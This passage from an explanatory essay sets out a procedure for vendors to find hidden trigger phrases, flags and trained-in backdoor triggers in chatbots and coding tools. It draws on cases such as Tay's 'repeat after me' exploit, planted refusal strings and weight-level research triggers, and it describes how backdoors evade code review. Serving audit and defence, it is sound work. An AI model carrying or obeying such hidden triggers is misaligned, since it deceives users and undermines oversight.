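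Microsoft could also have used its own logs to see how widely the story had spread, because people who believed the press reports typed "#mode friend" into Bing Chat. A company that sees thousands of customers typing a command it never built can tell them that the command doesn't exist.

### Who finds triggers

Most of the triggers that outsiders have confirmed since 2025 were in Anthropic's products. This may be because they were easier to find there. Claude Code was installed on customers' computers as JavaScript that anyone could search, and many of its users were programmers who knew how. The HERMES.md rule produced an unexpected bill or an error message, which people notice. A rule on a phone app's server that made some answers slightly vaguer could go unnoticed for years.

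Suppose two vendors each have ten hidden triggers. Outsiders have a 50% chance of finding each one in the first vendor's readable program, and a 5% chance of finding each one in the second vendor's closed service. On average, they will find five in the first and 0.5 in the second. The chance that they find none in the second is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a clean record is weak evidence that the service has few triggers.

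Readers found Fable 5's invisible safeguard within hours because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card. Nobody discovered it by measuring bad answers. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with pointing it out. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such an intervention, which leaves open whether Anthropic or any other company had used one without announcing it.

Ordinary software also has many hidden functions. MITRE's *CWE-912* covers functions that are undocumented, outside the product's specification and without an entry point obvious to users or administrators. Its examples include games hidden as jokes, fixed accounts that reduce support costs, and malicious code. GCVE's *CWE-912 Hidden Functionality*, a page in a public database, lists 161 vulnerabilities under this heading. In one, the maintainer of sweetalert2, a JavaScript component for pop-up messages,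 had added audio and video messages unrelated to its purpose. GCVE's *CWE-489 Active Debug Code* lists another 141 under leftover debugging code. The true totals must be higher, since the database contains only what people have found, reported and filed under these headings.

### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000³, or 10^15, possible three-token phrases. A tester who knows nothing about a trigger would need about 32,000 years to try them all at 1,000 tries a second, and still about 32 years at a million tries a second.

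Phrases that people choose are easier to guess. If both words in "copper teapot" come from a list of 20,000 common words, there are 400 million possible two-word combinations. At 1,000 a second, the toy shop could try them all on its own server in under five days. A customer who can send one message a second would need almost 13 years.

Vendors more often test by sampling, which means sending many realistic messages and looking for anything odd. If a trigger fires in 1 of every 1,000 messages, the chance that 3,000 random messages all miss it is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A tester who sees nothing odd in 3,000 messages can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of messages, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million messages.

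Customers soon have a billion chats with a chatbot, and a trigger that people meet once in 100 million chats will come up about ten times in that many. A vendor that runs 300,000 test chats before release has a 0.3% chance of seeing the trigger, while the chance that it never appears in a billion customer chats is about 1 in 22,000.

These figures hold only if the test messages resemble customers' messages and the tester notices when the chatbot's behavior changes. Either condition can fail. An engineer's practice project, for example, probably won't have a rival program's file names in its commit messages. Fable 5's safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic, so 3,000 random requests had a 59% chance of including at least one that it limited. But the tester would have seen only an answer that was perhaps a little worse than usual.

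MITRE recommends a method that uses this failure. The tester runs the ordinary tests, records which code they execute, and then closely inspects the code that never ran. In the toy shop's program, that code would include the line that selects the staff price list, because no tester typed "copper teapot". In a large program, it also includes thousands of lines for handling rare errors. The method can't find anything in a system prompt or a model's weights, because a computer doesn't execute either line by line.

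Most customers can look for hidden triggers only by guessing and sampling. The vendor has the code, rules, prompts and training data, and can start with what it already knows.

### Listing every trigger and flag

The release procedure begins with a list of every trigger, server-side rule and feature flag, each with an owner and an expiry date. An entry for the toy shop might look like this:

```
trigger:  "copper teapot", exact match, anywhere in a message
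where:    server-side rule
effect:   quotes staff prices
owner:    web team
reason:   testing the staff discount
told to:  staff
expires:  31 March
```

The "told to" line shows whether the shop has a hidden mode. If customers can set off the trigger but aren't listed on that line, somebody has to decide whether this is acceptable. A classifier has no trigger phrase to list, so its entry describes the subject it detects and what happens when it detects it.

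Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, already runs a system like this for the experimental settings on the browser's flags page. When the page had about 600 entries, Chromium wrote in an early version of its instructions that many were obsolete but each still exposed a setting to users. Chromium says every entry now needs at least one owner, which can be a person or a team's mailing list, and that owners are notified when the flag expires.

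A flag's expiry date is a version number. If the current version is 140, flags set to expire in 140 or later still work. Those set for 138 or 139 are off, though a user can temporarily restore them, and those set for 137 or earlier are permanently gone. A team that wants a flag never to expire must give a written reason and get approval. Approval is likely only if the team has been asking users or developers to change the flag for at least six months and plans to continue. An automatic test checks the format of the list of permitted exceptions, according to a note in the file (Chromium, 2019).

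Chromium's process would have helped sendmail, whose DEBUG command lasted for years because people found it convenient and nobody had to justify it again. But Chromium applies the process only to its flags page and makes no promises about command-line switches, a gap that a chatbot vendor should avoid.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar recommendation in its draft guide to secure software development, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), which suggests documenting each setting's purpose, default value, possible effect on operations and relationship to other settings. The last item is the one that would have helped with HERMES.md. Anthropic's billing rule and Claude Code's copying of commit messages each made some sense separately, but a list that connected them might have exposed the problem.

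### Searching the shipped package as well as the source

The list contains only what people remember, so the next step is to search the code. Testers have to search both the source and the package that customers receive, because the two can differ after the build. Anthropic's build removed undercover mode from the public version of Claude Code, but the package accidentally included a source map. Searching only the source would have turned up undercover mode, even though customers didn't have it, and missed the source map. NIST likewise recommends reviewing readable code, with experts checking for backdoors, and testing the finished program.

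MITRE rates automatic code analysis tools as highly effective at finding leftover debugging features. These tools trace data from where it enters a program to where it has an effect. To find triggers, a tester can search for every line that compares text from a request with a fixed string. In the 2025 version of Claude Code, this search would have found the 14 phrases that set a thinking budget, and comparing them with Anthropic's guide would have shown that the guide omitted ten.

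The search should also cover third-party code, since websites that used sweetalert2 got its maintainer's messages along with the pop-ups. OWASP, a security nonprofit, tells testers in version 4 of its standard for checking applications to verify that neither the source code nor third-party libraries contain undocumented accounts or other hidden functionality that attackers could use. A separate item covers Easter eggs and other unwanted functions. Both items apply only at the strictest of the standard's three levels, so a product can pass at the lower levels without either check.

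Google's Android Developers guidance is more direct, listing hidden menus and options that avoid payment among the test features that the public should not be able to reach. The copper teapot discount would nearly fit this description.

### Collecting candidate strings

The tester combines the strings found in the search with phrases from server-side rules, system prompts and documentation, including old editions that customers may still follow. A single rule can supply several phrases. For example, the routine that caught sasha-id matched strings associated with both Hermes and OpenClaw, according to Everything-PR.

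Error logs, customer complaints and press reports are also worth searching. Soundslice's logs, for example, showed what people believed the product could do. The tester should also try the obvious guesses, because attackers will. Security researchers call this "Try All Common Switches", and GCVE's *CWE-912 Hidden Functionality* gives "--debug" as an example of a switch that can reveal sensitive information.

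The tester then adds a few near misses for each string, such as a lower-case version or one with a different ending, to see how loosely a rule matches. The tester also adds invented strings as controls, such as "#mode neighbour" for Bing Chat, because a model may respond to anything that looks like a command as if it were real. With 500 strings and three variations of each, the tester has 2,000 candidates.

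### Sending paired requests

The tester now sends each request twice, once with the candidate string and once without it, and compares everything that comes back. For the toy shop, the results might look like this:

| What to compare | Question alone | With "copper teapot" | With "silver kettle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | £30 | £21 | £30 |
| Model | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| Tools used | Price lookup | Staff price lookup | Price lookup |
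| Price of the request | 0.4p | 0.4p | 0.4p |
| Stop reason | Finished | Finished | Finished |

A tester who checked only the answers would have caught this trigger but missed HERMES.md, which changed the bill but not the answer. Checking the stop reason would have exposed Anthropic's refusal string. Checking the model's name would reveal a switch to a weaker model, if the vendor reports which model replied.

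Prices, tools, model names and stop reasons barely vary between ordinary requests, so a single difference is worth investigating. Repeating the requests with and without the string a few times, in both orders, will usually show whether the string caused it. Answers vary even when the request stays the same, so the tester has to collect many and have them graded by someone who doesn't know which requests contained the string. With 2,000 candidate strings and a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about 100 will look like triggers even if none of them are. Testing those 100 again with fresh requests leaves about five, and a third round will probably eliminate those too.

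The tester also has to try the string everywhere that text can enter. sasha-id's trigger worked from a commit message, and a tester who only typed it into the chat might have missed it. Olejnik mentions that one of Claude's test strings could reach the model through comments, pasted logs and bug tickets. With 2,000 candidates, five places and three repeats of each pair of requests, the tester sends 60,000 requests. At one US cent each, they cost $600, and at ten a second they take 100 minutes.

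Testers looking only for charges or refusals can send far fewer requests by putting 100 strings in each one. If a request triggers a charge or refusal, they can find the responsible string by repeatedly halving the list. This works poorly for detecting changed answers, because a hundred odd phrases in a message will affect the answer even if none of them is a trigger.

Three tries are enough to catch a trigger that works nearly every time. If a trigger works only 20% of the time, all three tries will miss it about half the time (0.8^3 = 0.51), and the tester needs 14 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

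The test requests should come from ordinary customers' accounts, some with credit and some without. Employees' accounts may have different flags. At Anthropic, for example, an internal experiment made it harder for engineers to reproduce Claude Code's forgetfulness bug.

### Examining the weights

Paired requests can confirm a trained-in trigger if the phrase is among the candidates tested, but testers can't get that phrase from the code. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes such triggers as nearly invisible to code review and automated code analysis.

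Vendors are much better placed than customers to find hidden triggers. A company that fine-tunes a model has the earlier version and the fine-tuning data, so it can compare the two versions' weights and search the data for unusually frequent phrases. It should then test any suspicious phrases using the paired requests. The company should repeat this search after any further training, since new data can introduce a new trigger. A clean result is only mild reassurance, because published methods can miss a trigger, especially one trained to evade them.

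The toy shop can't do any of this with a model it rents, but it can ask the AI company what tests it ran. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is a useful outline for that question because it separates tests of the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page also lists a set of practices for generative AI, published in July 2024.

### Permission in place of a phrase

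Some of the triggers on the list will have a good purpose. For these, the last step is to replace the phrase with account permissions. The toy shop's staff can then log in, the server can check who they are, and "copper teapot" no longer needs a special effect. MITRE similarly recommends that manufacturers use cryptography to control access to features they don't want to expose, and clearly document every interface.

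A secret phrase is a password that all its users share, and anyone can paste it into someone else's document. NIST recommends prohibiting default passwords and secrets written into the code, which covers both sendmail's "wizard" password and a phrase like "copper teapot".

After the change, the tester repeats the paired requests with the old phrase and keeps that test for later releases, as NIST's draft suggests for any reported vulnerability. The tester also has to check whether anything else still turns on the mode. After the quick repair to sendmail, typing "debug" no longer worked, but an empty line still turned on the debugging mode.

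Requiring permission can't replace rules against abuse, because abusers won't apply for it. A vendor can still keep a rule's exact test secret while telling customers each time the rule affects their request. These notices help anyone probing the rule, but they also let a customer who has done nothing wrong find out on the first day instead of when the bill arrives.

### What European law requires

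The guidance from MITRE, OWASP and NIST is advice, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding. Most of the Act does not apply until December 11, 2027, though the duty to report security problems began on September 11, 2026. Companies that violate the main security requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The act covers software products and any remote processing they need to work, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had someone design it. One example in the act is a mobile app that depends on the manufacturer's own API. A coding assistant that runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to its vendor's server seems to qualify. A chatbot available only through a website may not, because the act excludes websites that don't support a product's functions and leaves ordinary cloud services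 to another law. The act could therefore cover a server-side rule for customers who use the app but not cover the same rule for those who use the browser.

The act requires products to have secure default settings, protect against unauthorised access and limit the ways an attacker can reach them. Manufacturers must also test their products' security regularly. A command like DEBUG would probably break several of these requirements. The refusal string might also have been a problem, because products must protect their essential functions against denial-of-service attacks, and a stranger could cause roughly that by posting the string.

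But the act covers cybersecurity, and several of the cases had little to do with that. The HERMES.md rule, for example, overcharged people but didn't give anyone unauthorized access. None of the act's essential security requirements obliges a vendor to tell customers that certain words change the chatbot's answers.

### The earliest test for each case

The table shows the earliest step in the procedure that would probably have revealed each problem, assuming that the vendor carried it out honestly.

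| Case | Earliest test | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA's plus sign | Searching the code | An editing command that the 1966 paper did not mention |
| Sendmail's DEBUG | Listing triggers | A testing command with no expiry date, on by default |
| Tay's "repeat after me" | Paired requests | Tay posting whatever followed the phrase |
| Bing Chat's Friend mode | Listing triggers, after the press reports | An entry if Microsoft had built it, and none if Bing Chat had made it up |
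| ChatGPT's blocked names | Listing triggers | A filter that ended chats, and names on it without a good reason |
| Anthropic's refusal string | Paired requests | Claude stopping when the string was in a document |
| Anthropic's redacted-thinking string | Paired requests | No reliable effect on several models |
| "Megathink" in Claude Code | Searching the package | Ten phrases missing from the guide |
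| Claude Code's undercover mode | Listing flags | Project maintainers missing from the "told to" line |
| The HERMES.md rule | Paired requests | The same greeting charged to a different balance |
| Fable 5's invisible safeguard | Listing triggers | A rule designed so that users would not notice it |
| "Quartz ledger:" and similar research triggers | Examining the weights | Part of the phrase |

Some of these placements are debatable. A good list might have caught HERMES.md if the entry had mentioned where the text in the system prompt came from. Tay's testers would have needed to think of "repeat after me", an easy guess now but perhaps not in 2016.

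### Costs and limits

Sending the requests takes far less effort than keeping the list up to date, following up false alarms and arguing about expiry dates. Chromium describes permanent flags as a continuing burden on engineering, testing and support, so deleting old switches may save teams enough work to offset part of this effort.

A test before each release is also not enough for a product that runs partly on a server. Anthropic could change its billing rules without publishing a new version of Claude Code, and it can turn on a flag the same way. Vendors would have to repeat at least the paired requests whenever someone edits a rule, a system prompt or a classifier. If these edits happen daily, vendors will probably test only the strings connected with each change and miss some interactions.

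Combinations are harder to test. If a rule reacts only when two of the 2,000 candidates appear together, there are 1,999,000 pairs to try, before counting different positions and repeats. Conditions outside the text, such as the idle hour that triggered memory problems in Claude Code, need separate tests. Classifiers react to subjects rather than specific strings, so testers can estimate how often they misfire but can't list every input that triggers them.

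The list of triggers is sensitive because an attacker could use it to learn what to type or avoid. Chromium publishes its list of flag owners and advises teams whose names are secret to use a mailing list with a less revealing name. A company with many rules against abuse would more likely keep its list internal, and outsiders would have to trust that it exists.

The procedure works best against forgetfulness and misunderstanding, which seem to account for DEBUG, the refusal string and HERMES.md. It can't do much about a rule that a company wants to keep. Anthropic's staff knew about Fable 5's safeguard, described it in the system card and released it anyway. An employee who wanted to hide a mode could leave it off the list. A search of the code would probably still find the trigger phrase, unless the employee had trained it into the weights.
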